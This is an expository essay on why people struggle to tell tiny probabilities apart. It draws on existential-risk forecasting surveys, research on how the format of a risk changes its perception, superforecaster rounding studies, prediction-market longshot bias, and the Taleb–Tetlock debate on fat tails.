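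Public opinion might therefore split much as the insurance bids did, with some people dismissing the elevator and others expecting it to be built. A poll average of 5% could mean that everyone thinks the chance is 5%, or that nine people in ten say zero and the tenth says 50%. Readers could tell which only if the pollster published the individual answers.

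## How the form of the question changes the answer

Alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. It asked them for the percentage chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people ten events with known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

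The tournament's own participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They answered only in percentages.

| Who answered | Form of the answer | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public | Percentage | 5% | 2% |
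| Public, follow-up | 1 in X, after ten examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's percentages fell between those of the two skilled groups. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalls briefly wondering whether asking random people on the internet would have been enough. But in the follow-up, the same public gave figures more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters'.

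Nothing in the follow-up, including its list of coin tosses and lightning deaths, could justify such a drop. To move from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a person would need evidence that is about 790,000 times as likely to appear if humanity survives as if it doesn't.

However, the ratio between the two risks hardly changed. The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the percentage version and 50% in the 1-in-X version. People seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how the risks compared but almost no fixed idea of how large either was.

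### Two changes at once

The institute changed both the number format and the examples, so the survey can't show which change lowered the answers. The institute also asked the same people again, and some may have taken a list of rare events as a hint that their first answer was too high.

Number format could matter because people usually see percentages between about 5% and 95%, in election forecasts or exam results, and see "1 in X" used for lotteries and lightning. A person who thinks in whole percentages can't go below 1% without saying zero. Some researchers use scales with the same limit. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, a study of how people react to drug warnings, gave participants risks of 0.1% and 0.01% but let them answer only in whole percentages, so no answer could be exactly right. Their answers were well above the stated risks.

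But the public still gave tiny probabilities for nearer dates when asked for percentages. Their median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

The examples affected the answers. The least likely of the ten was the chance that a random newborn becomes US president, 1 in 10 million, and the median answer for extinction was only slightly lower, at 1 in 15 million. When Karger's team later removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may only want to say that the risk is very low. If they only want to say that, "1 in 15 million" just means "very low", and a different list would have produced a different number.

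Percentages can work the same way. Karger paraphrases an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI and put the chance at perhaps 15%.

Four groups, answering in percentages or in "1 in X", with or without examples, would be enough to separate the effects of the two changes. The examples would need converting for people who answer in percentages, so that the lightning risk becomes 0.0003%. A fifth group could answer in "1 in X" after seeing only common events, such as a 1 in 6 roll of a die. If its answers stayed near 5%, the format itself would have little effect.

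### Would experts shift as much?

An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity to readers of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected the question's format to affect the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. One reader accepted this but pointed out that switching format could lower the superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, and both groups would still have shifted less than the public.

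In that case, the medians for AI would be about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 for experts. The widest disagreement in the tournament would almost vanish, and both groups would seem unworried. Karger said in 2024 that his team hadn't yet tried the follow-up on either group.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. This is weak evidence that their views would withstand a change of format, because the discussion tested arguments while the form of the question stayed the same. The Forecasting Research Institute has also scored participants on 38 near-term questions (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*), but we can't tell from their answers which format suits a question about 2100.

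The spread within each group is better evidence. Among 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) converts the forecasts of all participants into yearly risks. For AI, the forecast at the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the one at the 5th percentile, even without the seven forecasts of exactly zero, six of which came from superforecasters. Grilo calls a forecast of zero unreasonable but supposes that these forecasters meant "astronomically low".

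So people who answered the same question in the same format differed by nearly as much as the public's two medians did. Many superforecasters were clearly willing to write tiny percentages, which supports the employee's view that a new format would change their answers less. But no single number naturally represents a group this divided. For example, Grilo's ordinary average of the yearly AI risks was 22 times his geometric mean, which in effect averages the orders of magnitude.

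### Why "1 in 200" feels larger than "5 in 1,000"

Psychologists have also studied the "1 in X" format without any list of examples. In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues asked 63 women in an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya. Some read that the risk of catching malaria there was 1 in 200, and others read the same risk as 5 in 1,000. On a seven-point scale of probability, the first group rated the risk 3.8 and the second 3.1. The first group also found it more worrying (5.2 against 4.2), although both groups thought malaria equally severe.

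People rated 3 in 48 and 10 in 160 about the same, so the effect seems to occur only when the numerator is one. A later meta-analysis pooled 11 comparisons with 1,131 people and found an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations, smaller than the first experiments had suggested. Three of its five new replications did not find a statistically significant effect on their own.

Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *"1-in-X" bias*, had people translate ratios such as 1 in 13 or 7 in 91 into numbers, because a difference in ratings doesn't show which format misleads people. Participants overestimated the risk in both formats, by 6.0 percentage points with "1 in X" and by 3.5 with the equivalent ratio. Those who were better with numbers made smaller errors, but the format affected them just as much.

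These results are consistent with the tournament survey, even though estimates in the "1 in X" form were much lower there. The experimenters gave people a probability and asked how large it felt, while the institute asked people to produce a probability. If "1 in 1,000" feels larger than 0.1%, people have to write a bigger X to express a tiny chance.

For a true chance of 1 in 13, or 7.7%, the errors that Sirota and colleagues measured would produce answers of 13.7% and 11.2%, a ratio of about 1.2. No effect in these experiments comes close to a factor of 750,000, so the examples, or the freedom to write any X, probably explain most of the drop. The experiments do use much larger chances, though. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people also saw "1 in x" as riskier than the same figure in percentages, but the smallest risk in that comparison was 0.1%, and the gap between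 formats may already have been narrowing there.

The effect extends beyond medicine. In *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, 76.5% of people who read a rise in immigration as "1 in X" called it high, compared with 54.1% of those who read the same rise as a percentage. Pighin (2023) notes that researchers have mostly measured ratings and intentions in imaginary situations, so there is less evidence from choices with real consequences.

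It isn't clear why the format has this effect. Savadori and Pighin (2025), in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, ran ten experiments and concluded that "1 in 50" brings examples to mind more easily than "20 in 1,000". Participants said it did, but they took just as long to produce an example in either format, and the effect was no stronger for a familiar disease than for an obscure one. The explanation therefore rests mainly on what people reported about their own thinking.

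### Looking at the top number

Other experiments seem to show the reverse. People tend to prefer a lottery with 10 winning tickets in 100 to one with a single winning ticket in 10. Psychologists call this denominator neglect, because people focus on the number of winning tickets and give too little weight to the total. Denominator neglect should make "5 in 1,000" more alarming than "1 in 200". Sirota and colleagues point out that denominator neglect usually appears when people compare two ratios side by side, while the 1-in-X effect appears when they judge one ratio alone.

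Denominator neglect may also make one in a thousand and one in a million feel alike, since they differ only in the denominator, which people tend to neglect. Writing them as 1,000 in a million and 1 in a million moves the difference to the numerator, which people notice. This should help readers tell them apart, although the ratio experiments mostly compared equal chances and so don't test it.

### Very unlikely

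Phrases are vaguer than any of these formats. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on the context. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* reports that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, says "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He also argues that prominent experts like such phrases because a precise forecast could only damage their reputation.

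Official definitions of phrases for unlikely events can cover a wide range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for any chance up to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for any chance up to 1%, so both labels fit one in a thousand and one in a million. European medicine leaflets use "very rare" for side effects that affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. That label excludes one in a thousand but covers both one in a million and one in a billion.

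People who are given only a verbal description of a risk tend to overestimate it. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read only words gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who read words and numbers together, and the gap was widest for the least likely side effects. So someone who reads that a space elevator is "unlikely" within five years will probably imagine a chance far above one in a million.

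### Comparison events, scales and dots

Several aids might help people judge small probabilities, but they help in different ways. An aid can make answers more consistent, so that they don't contradict each other or change with the wording. It can make people more sensitive to differences in probability, or make their estimates more accurate.

The best-supported way to make people more sensitive to differences between small probabilities is to give them comparison events. Kunreuther's participants, for instance, needed fairly rich comparisons before they could judge how safe a chemical plant was. Those participants were given the probability. When people have to estimate it themselves, the list of events also suggests a range for the answer, as the institute's list probably did.

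The list also has to state the time period, because a reader who mistakes a lifetime risk of lightning for a yearly one will misjudge every risk compared with it. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a review for people who write medical decision aids, recommends stating the group and the time interval, as in "every year, 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes".

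Visual aids can also make people more sensitive to differences between small probabilities. In 2001, Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham published a survey about paying for safer cars. People who saw the risk on a logarithmic scale, or as marked dots in a large array, offered more for a larger reduction in their risk of death. Without a visual aid, the size of the reduction had little effect on how much people offered.

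On a metre-long logarithmic line that runs from certainty at the top to 1 in 10 million at the bottom, one in a thousand and one in a million are 43 cm apart, compared with one millimetre on an ordinary line. But someone who reads the line as a ruler may think one in a million is twice as unlikely as one in a thousand, rather than a thousand times, because it is twice as far from the top. The line also has no zero, and its bottom end may suggest an answer, just as the least likely example on a list does.

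An array of dots can show the true proportion. A million dots spaced a millimetre apart fill a square metre. In that square, one in a thousand is a red patch about 3 cm across, and one in a million is a single red dot that most people would have to search for. Small arrays have worked well in experiments. Pighin and colleagues found that a picture of 10 or 100 figures removed the 1-in-X effect for a 10% risk. A verbal comparison with drawing a red ball from a jar had not removed it for a risk of 1 in 200. In *Too Worried to Judge*, a study of medical test results, people who saw icons found the data easier to understand and responded more to differences in probability than people who read the same frequencies in words. Neither study used chances near one in a million.

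A micromort, a unit introduced by the decision analyst Ronald Howard, is a one-in-a-million chance of dying. On the figures given earlier, an average American's yearly risk is about 122 micromorts from road crashes and 13 from fire, while one airline boarding adds about 0.07. The unit gives all risks the same denominator, so a bigger number always means a bigger risk. But without a comparison, 13 micromorts is as hard to judge as 1 in 77,000.

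### Asking in steps

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes the forecasting institute's plans, which include asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as a lightning strike. A reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested asking for the order of magnitude first. People would choose a range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down.

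Asking people to work through a list of smaller and smaller odds should make them more sensitive to large differences between small probabilities. When asked about a space elevator within five years, a respondent would have to consider and reject 1 in 1,000 before settling on 1 in 100,000, a figure few would reach by thinking in percentages. But this method is an untested proposal, and the number of steps in the list could also influence the answer.

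Pinsent also suggested showing people what their answers imply. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% is implying that natural pandemics make up 80% of the biological risk. If they don't believe that, at least one figure has to change. This check makes answers more consistent, but it doesn't show whether they are all a thousand times too high.

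Breaking an event into parts, as with the five conditions for a space elevator, can change an estimate even more. In a comment on Morris's post, Grilo noted that the tournament counted a fall to about 5,000 people as extinction, a loss of 99.99994% of the population. He suspected that many forecasters had in mind a loss of 99% to 99.99%, and proposed asking about the stages in between.

A loss of 99% would leave 80 million people, and the population would have to fall roughly tenfold four more times to reach 5,000. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to the loss of 99% and a one in four chance to each further tenfold fall, given the one before. The chance of extinction is then 1% × 0.25⁴, or about 0.004%. If the forecaster had answered 1% for extinction, that would have been 256 times what their own beliefs imply.

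Splitting an event into stages tends to lower the estimated probability, as with the elevator, but listing separate causes and adding up their probabilities usually raises it, because each named cause reminds people of something they had overlooked. An estimate deserves more trust if both methods give similar results.

### Checking against known answers

Improvements in accuracy are the hardest to demonstrate, because nobody can check an estimate of the chance of extinction. Karger therefore uses questions with known answers, such as how many people lightning or falling fridges kill. He tried one on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. When Karger told her that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she thought stings were probably the greater danger and revised her guess to 1 in 70,000.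 The answer was around 1 in 50,000, so the comparison had reduced her error from at least a factor of 20 to a factor of 1.4.

That was one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether comparisons help on average. This one raised the estimate, so comparisons don't always push answers down. Karger also described early results from a larger experiment led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking gave more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. Only a few hundred people had taken part by then.

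A method that works for bee stings may fail for an event with no past record. Rodriguez used what she knew about allergies and lightning to judge which event was more likely. Karger suggests building up to the harder cases through intermediate ones, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Past records still help there, but changes in technology make them less reliable.

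## Can practised forecasters and markets tell small probabilities apart?

Most people never find out how good their guesses about rare events are. Superforecasters make hundreds of forecasts and see how each one turned out, and traders in prediction markets lose money when they misjudge the odds. If practice or the risk of losing money can teach people to tell one in a thousand from one in a million, superforecasters and traders should be able to do it.

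### Rounding nearly a million forecasts

Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments on world politics, with questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers to answer them. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 of these forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. To find out whether the exact numbers contained any information, they made the numbers vaguer and checked whether the forecasts got worse.

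They measured accuracy mainly with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.4², or 0.16, if it happens and 0.6², or 0.36, if it doesn't.

In one version of the test, the researchers divided the scale into seven equal bands, as some US intelligence reports do with phrases from "remote" to "almost certain", and moved each forecast to the middle of its band. Every forecast from 0% to 14% became about 7%. If a forecaster says 2% and the true chance is 2%, the average Brier score is 0.0196 before rounding and 0.0222 after it, which is 13% worse. If the forecaster couldn't tell 2% from 12%, rounding would do little harm and might even help.

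The table shows the average amount by which rounding raised the Brier score in each band, with the median in brackets. The bands above 56% mirror those below, because a 10% chance that something happens is a 90% chance that it doesn't.

| Forecast before rounding | Superforecasters | All forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14% | 85.8% (32.2%) | 3.4% (−0.5%) |
| 15–28% | 16.2% (12.1%) | 4.3% (3.7%) |
| 29–42% | 7.0% (4.1%) | 2.3% (2.2%) |
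| 43–56% | 1.8% (1.0%) | 1.3% (1.1%) |

Rounding hurt superforecasters far more at the bottom of the scale than in the middle. In the Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, Friedman says forecasters generally gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities. His example is the difference between 5% and 2%, so "very small" here means a few percent. Part of the 85.8% comes from the superforecasters' excellent scores, which were already so close to zero that a small loss was a large share of them.

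Across all forecasters, rounding the smallest forecasts worsened the average score but slightly improved the median. When Friedman and colleagues used a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more severely, rounding improved the median by 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters who wrote 1% or 2% would have done better to write 7%.

These data do not show that forecasters can tell one in a thousand from one in a million. About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, and 19% were exactly 0% or 100%. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 probability bands, each about nine points wide. A forecaster would need about a thousand bands of equal width to put one in a thousand and one in a million in different bands.

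The study suggests that people can learn precision. Forecasters randomly assigned to an hour of training in probability, or to teams, could use finer distinctions than the others. Education and skill with numbers made no detectable difference once the researchers allowed for forecasting skill.

### A million to one

People sometimes state much more extreme chances, and psychologists have checked how often they are right. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people questions with two possible answers, such as which of two causes of death is more common. Participants chose an answer and gave the odds that it was correct.

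If people used odds correctly, answers given odds of a million to one would be wrong about once in a million times. In these experiments, they were wrong roughly 4% to 10% of the time, and answers given odds of a thousand to one were wrong roughly 12% to 19% of the time. Larger odds did go with better answers, but when the stated odds rose a thousandfold, the error rate fell only by a factor of two or three. Participants were also willing to stake money on their odds.

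Critics of this kind of research, including the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, have objected that the quizzes contain too many trick questions, for which a sensible rule of thumb gives the wrong answer. Trick questions could easily double or triple an error rate. But here people were wrong at least 40,000 times as often as odds of a million to one imply, far too often for the choice of questions to explain.

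These participants were judging their own knowledge and had no training in forecasting. Superforecasters are probably more careful with extreme odds, but this is very hard to confirm from their past forecasts.

### Why a track record can't settle the matter

Suppose the true chance of an event is *p* and a forecaster says *q*. The forecaster's average Brier score is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

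Under the Brier score, a forecast of *q* for an event with true probability *p* has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Even a perfect forecaster can't avoid the first term. The second term is the penalty for a wrong forecast, and it depends on the difference between *q* and *p*, not their ratio. If the true probability is one in a million and the forecast is one in a thousand, the second term is about one millionth.

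The other common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is more sensitive to ratios, but the same mistake still lowers the score by only about 0.001.

| True chance | Forecast | Average cost, Brier score | Average cost, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
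| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.006 |

A tournament therefore gives forecasters almost no reason to work on tiny chances. A forecaster who spends a week finding out that a one-in-a-thousand chance is really one in a million improves their Brier score on that question by about 0.000001 on average. Spending the week finding out that a 50% chance is really 60% would improve it by 0.01, which is ten thousand times as much. Because mistakes about tiny chances barely affect scores, practice in tournaments can't teach people much about them.

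Pooling forecasts can reveal tiny differences in probability only if there are enough events. As with the shuttle's test flights, rejecting a one-in-a-thousand forecast as too high at the usual 5% level takes about 3,000 independent events, none of which happens. The 380 questions that Friedman and colleagues used are far too few. Even if every event they asked about had a one-in-a-thousand chance, there would be a 68% chance that none happened.

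The opposite mistake, saying one in a million when the truth is one in a thousand, is easier to catch. The event will happen about once in a thousand tries on average, and a single occurrence is a thousand times as likely under the higher chance. This is why Fischhoff and his colleagues could quickly show that their participants' odds were wrong. If those odds had been right, the chance of even one mistake in 100 answers given at a million to one would have been about one in 10,000.

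But even when such an unlikely event happens, the Brier score, a common scoring rule, barely separates a forecast of one in a million, which scores 1.000, from a forecast of one in a thousand, which scores 0.998. The logarithmic score separates them clearly, at −13.8 and −6.9. However, it gives minus infinity to a forecast of zero, so Friedman and colleagues changed every forecast of 0% to 1% before they used it.

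Superforecasters can tell 2% from 5%, but this skill may not carry over to much smaller probabilities. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament on existential risk had good records on ordinary questions, yet their estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction were many orders of magnitude apart. At most a few of them can have been close to the truth. It is reasonable to guess that habits such as starting from base rates also help with rarer events, but the tournament is a reason not to rely on that guess.

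### What traders pay for long shots

A prediction market rewards people for noticing that a probability is wrong. On Kalshi, a US exchange, a contract pays 1 dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If people are paying 5 cents for a contract on an event that has a 3% chance, a trader can profit on average by betting against the event.

Bettors on horse races have long paid too much for long shots, so they lose more on them on average than on favourites. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias. In 2010, Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers tested one explanation, that bettors enjoy taking risks, against another, that they misjudge small chances. They used bets on combinations of horses, such as the first two to finish, for which the two explanations imply different prices, and found that misjudgement fitted better.

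The bias also appears on Kalshi. For *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected the final prices of 46,282 contracts that traded between 2021 and April 2025 and, where possible, their daily prices up to ten days earlier. People who bought at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, including fees, while those who bought above 50 cents made a small profit. The percentage losses are large partly because the prices are so low. A 5-cent price for a contract that wins 3% of the time is only two percentage points too high, but buyers lose 40% on average before fees.

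Bürgi and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model in which traders disagree and the average trader's belief is slightly too close to 50%. In their preferred version, the average belief is *p* + 0.09 × (0.5 − *p*), where *p* is the true chance. This gives 4.6% for a chance of one in a thousand and 4.5% for one in a million. They fitted the model to ranges of prices ten cents wide, so it isn't evidence about how traders treat chances that small. But it resembles the pull towards the middle that Enke and Graeber found, and it shows that a small bias can nearly erase a thousandfold difference. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) similarly reports that political prices on Kalshi and on Polymarket, a larger rival, are often too close to 50%.

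The bias on Polymarket is less clear. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026 and found that the result depended on how they averaged returns. Buyers who paid less than 10 cents a contract lost 19.3% of what they spent, with a margin of error from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. When every contract counted equally, the loss was 6.3%. An event can have many contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. When every event counted equally, buyers gained 4.1%. Buyers' returns were lower on events with many contracts and on those where people spent the most.

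Their figures also show that buyers of these low-priced contracts lost 19.3% of their money, or 0.23 cents per contract, so the average contract cost about 1.2 cents. That price implies a chance of about 1 in 84, while the events happened about 1 in 104 times. The error is small for a chance of around one in a hundred, but for a one-in-a-thousand event, the same 0.23-cent excess would make the price more than three times what it should be.

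Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the losses among both new and experienced accounts. People who kept buying long shots did about as badly as those who bought them occasionally, so there is little sign that a small group of very poor bettors causes the bias.

Skilled traders could in principle correct the prices by betting against long shots. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that they hadn't done so on Kalshi because most of its markets were too small to interest professionals, and because traders may not have known about the bias. The profits were also risky. Traders who had offered the price themselves and paid at least 50 cents made an average of 2.6% per contract, but the standard deviation was 33%.

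### Why an impossible event can cost 4 cents

Even if every trader knew the true odds, the price of a very unlikely event would often stay far above them. One reason is the smallest price an exchange allows. During the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi's prices ran in whole cents from 1 to 99, so no price could imply a chance below 1 in 100. Polymarket allows some prices in tenths of a cent. If the highest bid on an event not happening is 99.9 cents and nobody will sell for less than a dollar, the midpoint implies a chance of 1 in 2,000, however unlikely the event is.

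Fees also distort returns on cheap contracts. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged a trader who accepted someone else's offer 7% × *P* × (1 − *P*) per contract, where *P* is the price in dollars, and rounded the total up to a whole cent. On 100 contracts at 1 cent each, the fee was 7 cents on a 1-dollar purchase. On a single 1-cent contract, rounding raised the fee to 1 cent and doubled the cost. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* starts from a model in which the price equals the true probability when there are no fees. Fees on winnings generally break that equality. Fees that are equal on both sides of a trade preserve it, but the returns after fees still show a form of the favourite-longshot bias. A 1-cent fee, for example, takes a fifth of a 5-cent stake but only about 1% of a 95-cent stake.

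In markets that take a long time to settle, the largest distortion comes from tied-up money. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) uses the example of the Polymarket question "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" For months, a contract that paid 1 dollar if he did not return cost about 96 cents. Even a trader who was sure of winning had a reason not to buy, because the money would be locked up for most of the year to earn about 4.2%. Anyone who read the prices as probabilities would have concluded that traders gave the Second Coming about a 4% chance.

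Gebele and Matthes describe the price as the probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. Suppose traders want a return of 4% a year. They will pay at most 1/1.04, or 96.2 cents, for a certain dollar a year from now, so nobody has a reason to push the price of an impossible event below 3.8 cents by betting against it. If the question takes five years to settle, the same calculation gives about 18 cents. In a market on whether someone will build a space elevator within five years, nobody would sell at a price matching the one-in-a-million chance that seemed reasonable for that deadline, and hardly anyone would buy at 18 cents.

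The two researchers estimated this discount from contracts whose outcomes were almost certain. Near-certain contracts on Polymarket look more underpriced the longer they have to run, and allowing for the discount reduced that pattern by 48% to 88%, depending on the method. Exchanges can shrink the effect by paying interest on traders' locked-up money, as Kalshi does. Its near-certain contracts stay closer to a dollar.

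Waiting can't explain the losses on Kalshi, however, because Bürgi and colleagues looked only at the last ten days before each market closed. Even if traders wanted a return of 20% a year, a ten-day wait would account for only half a cent of the price, much less than the two-cent gap between a 5-cent price and a 3% chance. Misjudgement probably accounts for much of the rest. In long-running markets, both waiting and misjudgement raise the price of an unlikely event, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each contributes. Metaculus users don't stake money, so tied-up funds can't explain why they gave a space elevator or skyhook a 3% chance by 2046.

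### Testing tiny probabilities directly

Neither track records nor prices can show whether people distinguish tiny chances, so researchers need another test. The Forecasting Research Institute proposed one in 2023. According to Morris, it wanted to test by experiment whether forecasters can compare very small probabilities. The institute planned to recruit top forecasters, give them good incentives and check two things.

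A consistency test would check whether forecasters' judgements contradict each other. A forecaster who says that one disaster is ten times as likely as another, and later gives both the same probability, fails the test. The test is easy to run, works at any probability and doesn't require waiting for a disaster, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

The institute would also ask forecasters about simulated worlds, where the researchers know the right answer. They could, for example, run a computer model of an epidemic ten million times and count how often the whole population dies. Forecasters would study the model's rules and estimate that frequency. This solves the problem of the 3,000 events, because a computer can produce as many as the researchers need. The weakness is that forecasters know a simulation's rules, while most of the uncertainty about a real long shot comes from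 not knowing them. Bad results would therefore be more informative than good ones, which would show only that people can handle tiny numbers. Someone who can't estimate small chances in a simple model is unlikely to manage it in the real world.

Stan Pinsent suggested in reply that the institute should first study the direction of the errors. He thought that people say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% much more often than the reverse, because they rarely think about events as unlikely as the smaller figure. In the experiments on extreme odds, people did the opposite and offered a million to one far too readily. The form of the question may explain the difference, since it is easy to add zeros to odds.

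In a 2025 report, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the ordinary forecasts of the 169 participants in its 2022 tournament, using 38 questions that had an answer by the middle of 2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

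The two groups disagreed widely about extinction, and this result doesn't show which was right. Morris points out that they had often agreed about the near-term questions, so the answers could hardly favour one side. There were also too few questions to learn anything about tiny chances. If all 38 had concerned one-in-a-thousand events, there would have been a 96% chance that none happened.

### Do tournaments say anything about rare extremes?

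Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, has long argued that forecasting tournaments miss what matters most about rare events. He and Tetlock described part of the problem in a 2013 paper on the difference between yes-or-no predictions and real exposure to risk. The dispute sharpened in 2022, when Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo criticised the research on superforecasting in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*.

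Forecasters in a tournament estimate the chance that something will pass a threshold, for instance that an epidemic will kill more than a million people, but the harm depends on how far past the threshold it goes. For many quantities, such as people's heights, this hardly matters, because a value that passes an extreme threshold usually passes it by very little. If a quantity follows the bell curve, the values more than three standard deviations above the mean are on average about 3.3 standard deviations above it. But wars, epidemics and financial losses have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than they would be under the bell curve. In a standard model of a fat tail, the chance of exceeding a size *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α, and the average size of the events that pass a threshold *K* is *K* × α/(α − 1). If α is 1.1, the average is 11 times the threshold, so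 even if forecasters correctly predict that an epidemic will pass a million deaths, they still know little about how many people will die.

Fat tails also make tiny probabilities important. Suppose the yearly chance is 1 in 100 for an epidemic that kills more than a million people, 1 in 1,000 for more than ten million and 1 in 10,000 for more than 100 million. Each tenfold increase in deaths is ten times less likely, so every step adds about equally to expected deaths. A forecaster who judges chances of a few percent very well but smaller ones poorly could miss most of those expected deaths. Taleb's group adds that past data are a bad guide to the largest events, because these may not have happened yet. They argue that society should prepare for such events without waiting for a forecast.

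Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that their programme had never set out to estimate extreme tails. It was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, which required questions with answers in the near future. They see the two programmes as complementary. Forecasters in tournaments try to catch as many real events as possible with few false alarms, while Taleb's group wants warnings about disasters that could threaten a whole society, even if most of the warnings prove wrong. Tetlock and his co-authors also admitted that they didn't know how much their methods improve judgements about rare, high-impact events.

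The two sides largely agree about what tournaments have shown. Taleb is right that good scores on questions about the next few months are not evidence of skill with one-in-a-million chances, and the scoring arithmetic supports this. They still disagree about whether anyone can do without estimates of such chances. Tetlock and his co-authors asked how Taleb's group can justify accepting so many false alarms without an unstated judgement about how likely the disasters are.

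That objection is strong when precautions compete for money. A government can't prepare fully for every catastrophe, and if it spends more on epidemics than on asteroid strikes, it is relying on some view of their relative chances or harm. Taleb's position is more convincing when a precaution is cheap compared with the disaster, because it would then be worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities. If a disaster would cost 10 trillion dollars, a precaution that reliably prevents it for 5 million is worth buying at one in a thousand and also at one in a million, where the expected loss is still 10 million. If the same precaution cost 1 billion dollars, it would still be well worth buying at one in a thousand, but at one in a million it would cost a hundred times the expected loss.

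## How the confusion distorts enthusiasm and planning

Enthusiasts for a long-shot technology often argue that it deserves a major effort because it breaks no physical law and would pay off enormously. Bradley Edwards, a scientist who designed a space elevator with NASA funding, made both points in AP's 2004 news story *Scientist has high hopes for elevator*. "It's not new physics," he said, and he expected the elevator to cost $10 billion and to make space travel cheaper and safer.

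### Not impossible, so pursue it

The conclusion needs a third premise about how large the probability is. A project that costs 10 billion dollars and would return 1 trillion dollars if it worked breaks even at a 1% chance of success.

| Chance of success | Value of the chance | Average result after paying the 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 90 billion dollars | gain of 80 billion |
| 1% | 10 billion dollars | zero |
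| 0.1% | 1 billion dollars | loss of 9 billion |
| One in a million | 1 million dollars | loss of almost 10 billion |

An enthusiast who says only that the elevator "might work" could mean any row of this table. At 9%, the Metaculus forecast for 2100, the project is a bargain. At either one in a thousand or one in a million, a sponsor should refuse to build it, so confusing those two chances doesn't change that decision. The confusion matters when someone decides how much to spend on research.

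The result also depends on the cost and the payoff. The Japanese construction company Obayashi plans an elevator that would cost 100 billion dollars, according to NDTV. At that price the break-even chance is 10%, and the Metaculus forecast is just below that.

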